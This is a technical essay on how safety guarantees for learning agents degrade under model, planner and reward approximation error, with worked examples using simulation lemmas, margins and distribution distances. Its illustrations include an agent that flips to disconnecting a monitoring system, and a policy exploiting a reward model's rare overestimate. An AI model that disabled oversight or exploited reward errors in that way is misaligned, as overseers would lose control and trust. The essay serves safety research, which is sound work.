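# Continuity of safety guarantees under approximation error in learning agents

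## What it means for a safety guarantee to be continuous

A safety guarantee is a proven statement about an artificial agent, such as that it earns nearly the best score available to it, that a certain bad event has at most a certain probability, or that it picks one action over another. Researchers usually prove such statements for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works, plans without error and pursues exactly the objective its designers intended. People can only build approximations of that agent, and the guarantee may or may not hold for them. Some guarantees weaken in proportion to the error, while others can fail completely at any error above zero.

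In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that reasons over a vast class of possible environments and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing risky. They prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best mentor grows more slowly than time, and that its optimizing policy does not trigger any given simple event before a mentor has. No computer can run this agent exactly, and they leave computable approximations to future work.

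In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant calls a design robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the agent being sufficiently powerful. He accepts that a system will stop working when its capabilities drop, but wants it to fail gracefully. His example is a machine that takes only actions it predicts humans would approve of. This works as intended if the predictions are perfect, but if they are not, errors can multiply as the machine bases predictions on other predictions, until it optimizes for something close to random. Conjecture, an AI safety company, puts the requirement more simply in a post, saying that the solution should keep working if the AI is not optimal or perfect.

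One commenter on Garrabrant's essay was less concerned, arguing that engineers can test whether a component is well above the capability level at which the whole system would fail. That is a fair reply for guarantees that weaken gradually, but no such level exists for a property that fails at every nonzero error.

### The agent and its stand-ins

The agent in most of these proofs has four parts. The model gives probabilities for what happens after each action. The planner uses the model to find the actions with the best expected outcome. The prior is the weight the agent assigns to each candidate environment before any data arrive, and the objective is the quantity it tries to maximize, such as a sum of rewards.

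Practical agents use substitutes for all four. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can generate. Suwandi examines what still holds when a trained predictor replaces this weighted mixture, and so stands in for both the model and the prior. Planners cannot examine every possible future, so they sample. MC-AIXI, a 2011 program by Veness and colleagues, plans with randomly simulated futures and replaces the class of all computable environments with a much smaller one. For the objective, developers use reward models, preference data or written principles. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) treats all of these as proxies that can miss what people intended, and adds that formal safety guarantees remain conditional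 on the chosen specification and world model.

The mathematics is usually set in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. Where a task has no fixed end, a discount factor below 1 multiplies each reward once per step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now, and the effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − discount factor), is 100 steps. A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within epsilon of the best possible.

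### Value, event and action

Proofs about learning agents give three kinds of guarantee, and the same approximation can preserve one kind and break another. A value guarantee limits how far the agent's expected reward falls below the best possible. An event guarantee limits the probability of something bad. An action guarantee specifies what the agent does in a given situation, such as waiting, deferring, or leaving its off switch alone.

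Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has one guarantee on its value relative to the mentor and another on events. Its decision about when to defer to the mentor is an action, and an approximate agent can get that decision right without keeping the guarantee on events. Suwandi derives a margin that keeps the deferral decision the same under approximation, then gives a counterexample in which the approximate agent defers when the exact agent does but fails to avoid bad events.

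### Usable and useless bounds

Let e be the approximation error, and let the shortfall be how much value the real agent loses, or how much more likely the bad event becomes, compared with the ideal agent. The guarantee is continuous if the shortfall is at most some function f(e) that goes to zero as e goes to zero.

Whether a guarantee is continuous can depend on how the error e is measured. Uniform error is the largest error over all states, actions or histories, and average error is the mean over the training data. An estimate that is exact in 999 of 1,000 equally common states and off by 1 in the other has an average error of 0.001 and a uniform error of 1. Training reduces the average error, but Suwandi points out that even a perfect training score does not constrain a model's predictions after actions that never occur in the data.

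A linear bound with a known constant is the best case. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves a standard one for a wider class of problems than ordinary expected reward. Under this bound, if the agent's estimate of every state's value is within e of the true optimum, and the agent always takes the action that looks best one step ahead, its policy's value is at most 2γe/(1 − γ) below optimal, where γ is the discount factor. The multiplier on e is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value at γ = 0.99 can be as high as 100, and a uniform error of 0.01 lowers it by at most about 2. The simulation lemma gives a comparable bound for errors in the agent's model of its environment.

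Some bounds shrink more slowly than the error. For an agent that plans exactly with a learned model, on tasks whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the lost value by √(1.39κη). Here η is the model's excess training loss in bits, and κ is the largest ratio of how often the relevant policies reach a situation to how often the training data do. With κ = 1, an excess loss of 0.01 bits gives a bound of about 0.12. Reducing the bound to 0.012 requires an excess loss 100 times smaller.

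A bound can be continuous and still too loose to be useful. Suwandi also bounds how far the learned model's predictions stray from the ideal mixture's in one particular environment. The squared differences, summed over an episode, are at most about 0.69κη·2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. This bound is linear in η, so it goes to zero as η does. But for K = 100, a program about as long as a dozen typed characters, 2^K is about 10^30. Over 1,000 steps the sum cannot exceed 2,000 anyway, so with κ = 1 the bound adds no information until η falls below roughly 2 × 10^−27 bits. A better proof would not tighten the bound much, because Suwandi also shows that infinitely many computable environments produce excess errors of this order.

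### Two actions

In the simplest example, an agent makes a single decision between action A, worth 1.00, and action B, worth 0.99, and its estimate of each can be off by 0.01. Its estimate of the best available value is then off by at most 0.01, but its choice can flip completely. If it estimates A at 0.99 and B at 1.00, it takes B every time. It loses only 0.01 in value, which is an excellent result for a value guarantee.

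Now let B be the same as A except that it disconnects a monitoring system, which lowers the objective by 0.01. An agent that chooses B instead of A still achieves 99 percent of the ideal value, but the probability that the monitor is disconnected rises from 0 to 1.

The same flip happens with learned models. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action succeeds half the time and a risky one slightly less often, but the learned model gives the risky one a slightly higher chance of success. If the risky action's true chance is 0.49, the model's estimate is 0.51, and both actions appear equally often in the training data, the excess training loss is about 0.0006 bits, and the planner always takes the risky action.

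*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives the usual reason not to worry when estimation errors change an agent's choice of action. When one action is better by much more than the noise in the estimates, the agent seldom chooses wrongly. When two actions nearly tie, choosing the wrong one loses little value. The losses come from gaps about the size of the noise, where neither the chance of a mistake nor the resulting loss is small. This argument is mostly right about value, though errors can also spread from state to state and make a clearly inferior action look best. It applies to safety only if the objective gives the harm its full weight. A near-tie between a safe and an unsafe action often means that the objective gives the harm too little weight, but it can also mean that the designer balanced the two on purpose,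 as in some schemes for getting agents to accept shutdown.

### Berge's maximum theorem

In 1959, Claude Berge proved the general result behind the example. It concerns optimization problems that depend on a parameter, such as an estimated reward. If the payoff changes continuously with both the choice and the parameter, and the set of available choices is closed and bounded and changes continuously with the parameter, then the best achievable payoff is a continuous function of the parameter. The set of best choices need not change continuously. As the parameter approaches a value, the best choices can only approach choices that are best at that value, but the set can lose members abruptly as soon as the parameter moves away.

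*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) gives a simple example, where the problem is to choose y between 0 and 1 to make xy as large as possible. The best y is 0 at x = −0.001 and 1 at x = 0.001, and at x = 0 every y in the range is equally good. Over the same change in x, the best payoff rises only from 0 to 0.001.

An agent can be wrong about both which choices it has and what they are worth. Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026), in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, let both the payoff and the set of available choices be approximate. If the approximations converge in a suitably strong sense and the choices stay within bounds, the optimal values converge too, and any limit of approximately computed best choices is a true best choice. But some true best choices may not be the limit of any approximately computed ones. In one of their examples,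 the payoff rises to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 2, and then rises without stopping, passing 1 at x = 3. If the choices run from 0 to 3, the points 1 and 3 tie for best. If the range extends even slightly past 3, its upper endpoint is the only best choice. So if x = 1 is the safe choice, an agent that slightly overestimates its range never takes it.

These failures of continuity can occur only when the ideal problem has a tie for the best choice, because when there is a single best choice, the approximate choices converge to it by Berge's theorem.

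### Margins

For a finite list of actions, let e be the largest error in any of the value estimates. The estimate for the best action is at least its true value minus e, and the estimate for any other action is at most its true value plus e, so the best action still has the highest estimate whenever the gap between its true value and the next best is larger than 2e. *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) uses this argument to show that a learner eventually stops taking suboptimal actions altogether. In the two-action example the gap is 0.01, so estimates accurate to better than 0.005 always produce the right choice, and the error of 0.01 was too large. An action guarantee with a margin holds fully while the error is below half the margin and can fail completely beyond that, rather than weakening gradually.

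An agent that passes through many states needs a margin in each of them. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) assumes a limit on how much probability lies in states with small margins. An error of size L in the scores can change the choice only where the margin is at most 2L, so under this assumption wrong choices become less frequent as the error shrinks. This gives little assurance of safety if the dangerous decisions are the ones with small margins.

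A margin can also turn a value guarantee into an event guarantee. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, assumes that the agent's estimated utility is within e of the true utility for every possible history. In the exact case, replacing each unsafe first action with a safe one that waits for the human raises true utility by at least a fixed amount Δ. A policy that acts unsafely with probability P therefore gives up at least PΔ of true utility. But a policy within ζ of optimal by the agent's own estimates gives up at most ζ + 2e of true utility, so P is at most (ζ + 2e)/Δ. If e and ζ are both 0.01, this bound is 3 percent when Δ is 1, but 150 percent when Δ is 0.02, which doesn't constrain P. The guarantee depends on the size of Δ and on an error bound that covers every history, including those that never came up in training.

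### Tightening a limit

Designers can also express safety as a cap on risk instead of a penalty. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) does this for language models. Its selector has a short list of candidate replies and a safe fallback, typically a refusal. Each candidate has a helpfulness score and a risk score relative to the fallback, and the selector picks the most helpful mixture of candidates whose expected extra risk is at most a cap T.

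They prove that if every risk score is within e of the truth, a mixture that meets the stricter cap T − 2e on the measured scores also meets the cap T on the true ones. The error counts twice because extra risk is the difference between two scores, and each can be off by e. With T = 0.10 and e = 0.02, the designer sets the cap at 0.06. If e is so large that T − 2e is negative, no mixture qualifies and the system gives the fallback.

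The choice of reply in this scheme can still change abruptly. When more helpful replies are also riskier, the best mixture sits exactly at the cap. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh show that tiny changes in the scores can then make the selector switch to a different mixture, or push the best mixture over the cap so that the selector falls back to the refusal. The risk guarantee still holds because every mixture the selector can switch to meets the cap.

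The theorem cannot provide a value for e. In their experiments, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh obtained the scores by asking the language model itself whether a reply was harmful, and tuned the cap on a small sample. They tested the selector on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. With one model, human raters judged that 5 percent of the selector's replies complied, compared with 27 to 32 percent for six rival methods. With the smallest model, whose risk scores were poorly calibrated, the rate was 41.5 percent, worse than all six.

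An agent can therefore be continuous in one respect and not in another. In the two-action example, the value of the agent's choice fell by only 0.01, and its incentive, meaning the estimated advantage of A over B, changed only from +0.01 to −0.01, but its act switched from A to B. For any property proved of an ideal agent, we need to ask whether the proof is about the value, the strength of the incentive or the act, and which of these change smoothly when the agent is only nearly ideal.

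## Errors in the model and the planner: the simulation lemma

An agent whose model of the environment is slightly wrong will misjudge how much reward each policy earns. The simulation lemma bounds that misjudgement. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that builds a model of an unknown MDP while exploring, because they had to know how accurate the model must be before the agent can rely on it.

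Their version requires every transition probability and reward in the model to be within α of the truth. The model's estimate of any policy's discounted value is then within ε of the true value, provided α is of the order of (ε/NTG)². Here N is the number of states, T is a number of steps somewhat longer than the effective horizon, and G is the most reward the agent can collect in T steps. The proof ignores paths that cross very unlikely transitions, because together they contribute little reward, and shows that every other path has nearly the same probability in the model as in reality. The condition is severe, since with 10 states, a discount factor of 0.99, values that can reach 100 and ε = 1, α must be below 10^−12.

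### Deriving the lemma

Later proofs are shorter and need much weaker assumptions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) reproduces one from Nan Jiang's lecture notes. The proof considers one fixed policy and assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's errors are uniformly bounded. In every state, the model's reward is within r of the true reward, and its distribution over next states is within total variation distance e of the true one, meaning that no event differs in probability by more than e.

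The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. This equation holds in the real environment and also in the model, with the model's rewards and transition probabilities. Subtracting the model's equation from the real one splits the gap between the true value and the model's value into three parts. The first is the reward error, which is at most r. The second comes from averaging the true next-state values over the model's distribution instead of the real one. Those values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a probability of e changes the average by at most e/(1 − γ), and this part is at most γe/(1 − γ). The third is γ times the average gap at the next state.

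If D is the largest gap in any state, then D ≤ r + γe/(1 − γ) + γD. Solving for D gives the classical form of the lemma:

D ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γe/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon enters the multiplier on the transition error e twice, because a single wrong step can affect all later rewards and because the agent takes many steps. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 9,900, so e must be at most about 0.0001 to keep the value error below 1.

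This guarantee is continuous, but the bound is usually loose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the bound with the actual error in a small engine-replacement problem, where the model is estimated from samples. With 25 samples for each state and action, the average error in the optimal value is 0.50 and the average bound is 14.0. With 5,000 samples, the figures are 0.036 and 1.02. The bound is about 28 times the error in both cases. The agent chose the optimal policy in all 200 runs, so the value error never reduced its reward.

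### Planning in the wrong model

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A planner does something else, since it searches for the policy that looks best in the model and then runs it in reality. Let π* be the best policy in reality, let π̂ be the planner's choice, and write V for true value and V̂ for value in the model. The loss V(π*) − V(π̂) is the sum of three differences:

[V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

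The first and last brackets each compare a single policy across the two environments, so each is at most B, the simulation lemma's bound. The middle bracket compares two policies inside the model, so it is at most zero if the planner is perfect, and at most ζ if the planner's choice is within ζ of the best in the model. The total loss is therefore at most 2B + ζ. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets for a policy designed in a simulator that wrongly predicts the effects of actions.

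The planner's share is usually the easier one to reduce. In an earlier paper, Kearns and Singh plan by value iteration, which repeatedly updates every state's estimated value from the estimates of the states that follow it. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. At γ = 0.99, 1,000 rounds reduce an initial error of 100 to about 0.004. By the bound in the previous section, acting greedily on those estimates loses at most 198 times that error, or about 0.85. Another 1,000 rounds make the loss negligible. More planning does not reduce B, which falls only with better data about the environment.

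It matters that the lemma holds for every policy, because a small difference between the best value in the model and the best value in reality does not limit the planner's loss, as Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) warn in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*. Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, but the model swaps these values. The best value is 1 in both the model and reality, but the planner chooses B and earns 0.

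Errors in the model also determine how large a margin the best action needs to be sure of being picked. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) studies agents that simulate what follows each candidate action, score the outcome between 0 and 1, and pick the action with the highest score. If each simulated step has an error of at most e and the scoring has an average error of at most v, the estimated value of a candidate is off by at most min(1, He) + v after H steps. The best candidate needs a margin of more than twice that bound. With 50 steps, e = 0.002 and perfect scoring, the margin must exceed 0.2.

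### The tight bound

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. It falls with probability e = 0.01 at each step, but its model omits this possibility. At γ = 0.99, the policy's value in the model is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The true chance that the agent is still earning after t steps is 0.99^t, and discounting multiplies this by another 0.99^t, so the true value is the sum of 0.9801^t over all steps, which is 1/0.0199, or about 50.25. The model therefore overestimates the value by about 49.75, while the classical lemma bounds the error by 99.

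The classical derivation overcounts because it adds a misplaced probability of e at every step, even for probability that was already misplaced. With e = 0.01, the total reaches 2 after 200 steps, although misplaced probability can never exceed 1. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the model's distribution over states and the true one, which is the probability mass on which the two agree. The overlap starts at 1 and keeps at least a fraction 1 − e of its value at each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − e)^t. In this example, that lower bound is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200.

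Outside the overlap, the model can be wrong by the whole reward of 1. Inside it, the error is at most r. Discounting these errors and adding them up over all steps gives

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − e))

With r = 0, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 49.75. Lobel and Parr use the same two-state chain to prove that no bound based only on r, e and γ can be tighter, even by a constant factor. In the formula, a transition error acts like a lower discount factor, with γ(1 − e) in place of γ.

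The bound is sub-linear in e because a larger error leaves less agreement to lose, so doubling e less than doubles the bound. At γ = 0.99 and r = 0, where no value exceeds 100, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Transition error e | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The tight bound improves greatly on the classical lemma when the model is poor, but hardly at all when the model is good, because the classical lemma is the best straight-line approximation to the tight bound near zero error. A designer who wants a loss of at most 1 therefore gains almost nothing from the tight bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from training simulators on a different objective.

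### Without discounting

Designers often judge agents that should run indefinitely by average reward, the long-run reward per step. In the chain above, the average reward is 1 if e = 0. For every e above 0, the agent eventually falls and its average reward is 0, even at e = 10^−9, when the fall takes a billion steps on average. An arbitrarily small error in the model therefore changes the guarantee from the best possible value to the worst.

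To compare this with the discounted case, we multiply the discounted value by 1 − γ, so that both measures run from 0 to 1. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) uses the same scaling. For the chain, the scaled value is 1/(1 + γe/(1 − γ)), which goes to 1 as e goes to 0 with γ fixed, but to 0 as γ goes to 1 with e fixed. It depends on how the effective horizon compares with 1/e, the average time until the fall. At e = 0.0001, it is 0.99 for γ = 0.99 but only about 0.01 for γ = 0.999999. The simulation lemma gives a continuous guarantee at each discount factor, but the error it allows shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows.

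The same jump occurs in Markov chains more generally. *A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (2011) notes that when the number of steps is unlimited, a Markov chain's long-run probabilities are not continuous in its transition probabilities. Results that recover continuity have to exclude the jump by assumption, and their assumptions differ.

Kearns and Singh's undiscounted version covers only policies whose average reward settles close to its long-run level within T steps, and it requires a more accurate model as T grows. In the chain with e = 0.001, the running average takes about 10,000 steps to fall to 0.1. The lemma then requires errors far smaller than 0.001, so a model that satisfies it must also predict the fall. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) treats undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches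 a goal. Its simulation lemma applies only if the model is accurate enough relative to the policy's expected cost, and the error grows as the smallest cost per step approaches zero.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes that every transition probability is either zero or above some floor. Two models that are close enough then allow the same transitions, and long-run behaviour varies continuously between them. A floor of 0.001 rules out a fall with probability 10^−9. *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* (Kantawala, 2025) proves that the loss in average reward is of order ε when the true model differs by ε from a simpler one, under an ergodicity condition that makes the long-run average the same from every starting state. The chain with e = 0 violates that condition, since its average is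 1 from one state and 0 from the other.

These are assumptions about the environment, and measuring a model's error on finite data cannot establish them. A million steps without a fall are good evidence that e is below about 0.00001, but no evidence that it is zero.

### What epsilon-optimality leaves open

If planning and modelling errors together leave an agent with an ε-optimal policy, whether this prevents a particular bad event depends on how much reward the agent loses if the event happens. If the loss is at least D, the event's probability is at most ε/D. Nayebi's corrigibility proof uses this step with a fixed gap between safe and unsafe actions. Kearns and Singh use it in the opposite direction to show that if no policy that stays within the states the agent knows comes within α of the optimum, then some policy leaves those states within T steps with probability above α/G.

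With γ = 0.99, e = 0.0001 and a planner within 0.5 of the best, the loss is at most 2 × 0.98 + 0.5, or about 2.5. An event that reduces value by 100 at the start then has a probability of at most 2.5 percent. For a reduction of 5, the bound is 50 percent, and for a reduction of 2, it exceeds 100 percent and so gives no guarantee.

Discounting gives late events little weight. At γ = 0.99, an event that destroys all future reward 500 steps from now reduces present value by at most 100 × 0.99^500, or about 0.66, so a policy within 2.5 of optimal can cause it with certainty. If the reward ignores the event, D is 0 and even an optimal policy may cause it every time. Making the event less likely requires a change to the objective or a separate constraint, because better models and planners do not help here.

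The overlap argument also applies to whole paths, which gives a second bound that does not depend on reward. For any fixed policy, the probability of any event within H steps differs between the model and reality by at most 1 − (1 − e)^H. If an accident within 50 steps has zero probability in the model and e is 0.001, its real probability is at most 4.9 percent. A designer can therefore check a policy for accidents in the model and use the result to bound the real chance of an accident, as long as e is a uniform error.

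### A model that is wrong in one place

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári call uniform error, the maximum over all states, "a rather unforgiving metric" and observe that most learning algorithms reduce a weighted average instead. In some problems uniform bounds are unusable because they are infinite. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) considers controllers whose costs grow without limit as the system moves away from its target, which makes the largest loss over all states infinite. The paper measures the loss in each state relative to a weight that grows with distance from the target, which gives finite bounds.

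Learning an accurate model also takes many samples. In the university lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson counts the samples an agent needs if it can query any state and action at will. Learning every transition distribution accurately by the direct method takes samples proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Finding one near-optimal policy takes samples proportional to states times actions, so with 1,000 states it needs about 1,000 times fewer. No algorithm can improve on that scaling in general, and the agent still has to sample every action in every state.

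Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, shows why a designer cannot simply drop the requirement. In his example, an agent in a grid must pass through the only gate in a row of obstacles to reach a reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode. The agent's simulator is correct everywhere except at the gate, which it represents as another obstacle. Averaged over a large grid, the simulator's error is close to zero, but it predicts that no policy can reach the reward. The agent has to try the obstacles one by one, as it would with no simulator.

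He proves the general result with a bandit problem in which many actions each pay off half the time, except one that pays off slightly more often. A simulator that assigns every action a payoff probability of one half is wrong about only one action, but it contains no information about which one. The agent therefore needs a number of real trials proportional to the number of actions to find it.

Jiang corrects the simulator as the agent acts. The agent follows the policy that looks best in the simulator, compares the result with reality, and replaces the transitions that turn out wrong. If the simulator is too complex to edit, the agent can treat a wrong state-action pair as the end of the episode, which discourages the planner from going there. The number of real trials then depends on how many transitions are wrong, not on the size of the environment. This works in full only if the simulator,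 after any subset of its errors is corrected, still predicts at least as much reward as the best real policy earns. The simulator without a gate predicts no reward, so it fails this condition. Jiang also proves that the agent must alternate between planning and acting, because collecting all the real data in advance is not enough.

The gate makes the agent miss a reward, whereas a simulator that leaves out a hazard may cause the planner to send the agent toward it. The repair algorithm finds such errors by running into them and starting a new episode, which is not possible if the first mistake is irreversible.

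Jiang also gives a more precise simulation lemma that weights each error by how often the policy reaches the state and action where it occurs. A simulator used to evaluate one known policy therefore needs to be accurate only in the states and actions that policy reaches. *Memphis* (2026) relies on this to build a simulated test for AI agents from a real attempt by the model under test, which gives the simulator observed facts about the situations the agent tends to reach. It distinguishes errors in those situations from coverage errors, which occur in situations nobody observed. An agent from another model family may reach different situations, which makes its score more prone to coverage error. *Memphis* does not estimate the one-step errors, so its bound explains the design but does not quantify how accurate a score is.

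### Low training error and high regret

A planner is the worst case for errors weighted by visits, because it uses the model to choose where to go. The same problem arises when the reward is learned. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of answer by 10 points and is exact on everything else. If that kind of answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training data, the model's average error on that data is 0.001. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward may give only that kind of answer, and then the average error on the policy's output is 10.

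Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the gap between training error and regret, the true reward lost compared with the best policy. They prove that for any given data distribution covering all states and actions, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model reaches that error and still leads to a policy with high regret. The guarantee is therefore continuous for each covering distribution, but a designer who knows only the error cannot tell whether it is small enough to ensure low regret. They show that similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy.

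Two 2026 papers include the missing quantity in their bounds. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* analyses language models trained on a reward learned from human preferences. Its bound combines the reward model's error on its training data with a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy's output moves away from that data. In the example above, the policy makes one kind of answer 10,000 times more likely than it was in training. The bound also requires the policy to assign zero probability to outputs that could never have appeared in training.

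*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar result for training against an easily obtained substitute for the true reward, and notes that the coverage factor can be infinite. To address this, it proposes choosing which outputs to score with the true reward so that they cover what the policy might come to favour under any reward in a plausible class. This minimises the regret bound for that class, but does not establish that the true reward belongs to the class.

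### Limiting how far the policy moves

The other remedy is to restrict the policy. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, consider an agent that learns a model from the data its current policy collects, uses the model to find a better policy, and repeats. In one of their examples, the current policy almost never takes the action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. The model has little data from that region and wrongly assigns one part of it a reward of 20. This error hardly affects the training loss, but the best policy in the model goes straight to that region.

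They limit each update by the importance ratio, which is how many times likelier the new policy makes an action than the current policy does. Let C be the largest such ratio in any state. They also require the new policy to use exactly the actions that the current one uses with some probability. If C is below 1/γ, the gap between the new policy's return in the model and in reality is at most

L × m/(1/C − γ)

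Here L is the average length of an episode under the current policy, and m combines the model's average reward and transition errors on the current policy's data. The transition error is measured by Wasserstein distance, which the next section covers. The bound contains no uniform error over states. The condition on C makes sense because a path of t steps can become up to C^t times more likely while discounting multiplies its weight by γ^t, and the total stays finite only if Cγ is below 1.

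This leaves little room when the horizon is long. At γ = 0.99, C has to stay below 1.0101, so no action may become more than about 1 percent likelier in one update. With L = 50 and m = 0.0001, the bound is 0.5 if the policy does not change, 1.0 at C = 1.005 and about 50 at C = 1.01. At γ = 0.9 the limit on C is 1.11. The policy can still change a lot over many updates, but the agent has to collect real data at every stage, so the model reduces the need for such data by less than it is supposed to.

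Delgrange and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee of safe policy improvement. The new policy improves on the old one in reality by at least its improvement in the model, minus an error term that goes to zero with m. "Safe" here means that the expected return does not drop much, so the limits on ε/D apply to any particular bad event.

Keeping the ratio strictly within the allowed range is hard with neural networks, so the DeepSPI algorithm follows the widely used method PPO, which removes the incentive to leave that range but does not prevent it. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with a similar model-learning objective, and it learned more accurate transition models. A variant that trained the policy only on paths generated by the model made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the baselines.

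## How the distance between distributions decides what is guaranteed

The simulation lemma measures a model's error by total variation distance. Deep SPI uses Wasserstein distance for the model and caps probability ratios for the policy. Developers who train language models usually limit the policy by KL divergence. Two distributions can be close by one of these measures and far apart by another, and which measure a designer needs depends on the kind of harm involved.

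### What each measure controls

Let P be the distribution of outcomes an agent produces, and Q the distribution that a model predicts or a trusted policy produces. A harm function assigns each outcome a number. A designer knows the average harm under Q and wants to bound it under P.

A density-ratio bound of C means that no outcome is more than C times as likely under P as under Q. The average of any nonnegative harm under P is therefore at most C times its average under Q, even if the harm has no upper limit.

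KL divergence is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. P can therefore make an outcome thousands of times more likely than Q does while adding little to the divergence, provided the outcome stays fairly rare under P. A limit on KL divergence controls bounded harms, but it controls unbounded harms only if very large values are rare enough under Q.

If the total variation distance between two distributions is e, no event's probability differs between them by more than e, so the average of a harm between 0 and B differs by at most B × e, as in the simulation lemma. This holds even if the harm jumps from 0 to B between neighbouring outcomes, but the harm must have an upper limit.

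Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn Q into P. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, define it equivalently as the largest difference between the averages under P and Q of any function with a slope of at most 1. So if a harm changes by at most L per metre, its averages under P and Q differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance, even if the harm has no upper limit. This bound doesn't apply to a harm that jumps, because no such L exists.

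A sequence of approximate distributions converges weakly to the true distribution if the average of every bounded, continuous function converges to its true average. Setwise convergence requires this for every bounded function, including those with jumps, but the speed of convergence can differ from one function to the next.

Some of these conditions imply others. A density ratio of at most C implies a KL divergence of at most ln C, and a KL divergence of k implies a total variation distance of at most √(k/2), by Pinsker's inequality. Convergence in total variation implies setwise convergence, which implies weak convergence. Convergence in Wasserstein distance also implies weak convergence, and on a closed and bounded region the two are equivalent. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most D times the total variation distance. Without such a limit, the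 Wasserstein distance can be large even when the total variation distance is small. For example, moving a probability of 0.001 by a million metres gives a total variation distance of 0.001 but a Wasserstein distance of 1,000 metres.

### A robot near a cliff edge

Suppose a robot's model predicts that it will stop half a centimetre short of a cliff edge, but the robot stops half a centimetre past the edge. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual positions is one centimetre. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the two distributions have no outcome in common. The predicted harm is 0 and the actual harm is 1. An error of only a micrometre could produce the same difference in harm if the robot stopped close enough to the edge.

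Total variation distance also cannot distinguish a dangerous error from a harmless one. It is 1 when the prediction is off by a centimetre, whether the robot is at the edge of the cliff or 100 metres away.

The Wasserstein distance can limit the probability of a fall when the model predicts a safety margin. Suppose the model predicts with certainty that the robot will stop at least a distance m from the edge. Any probability mass that ends up over the edge must travel at least m from its predicted position. If the robot falls with probability p, the average distance travelled is at least pm, so p is at most the Wasserstein distance divided by m. With a Wasserstein distance of one centimetre, a margin of 20 centimetres limits the chance of a fall to 5 percent, and a margin of a metre limits it to 1 percent. If the model gives a probability s to stopping inside the margin, the bound rises by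 s.

The bound is the best possible. A robot that stops 20 centimetres from the edge 95 percent of the time, and goes over it the other 5 percent, has a Wasserstein error of exactly one centimetre. Wasserstein distance is an average, so it permits rare large errors. If the error never exceeds one centimetre, a margin slightly larger than that rules out a fall.

*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) bounds the loss when an agent that acts over many steps plans perfectly in a wrong model. Let e be the largest Wasserstein error in the model's next-state distributions over all states and actions, and suppose the model's optimal value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. If the model's costs are correct, the loss is at most 2γLe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

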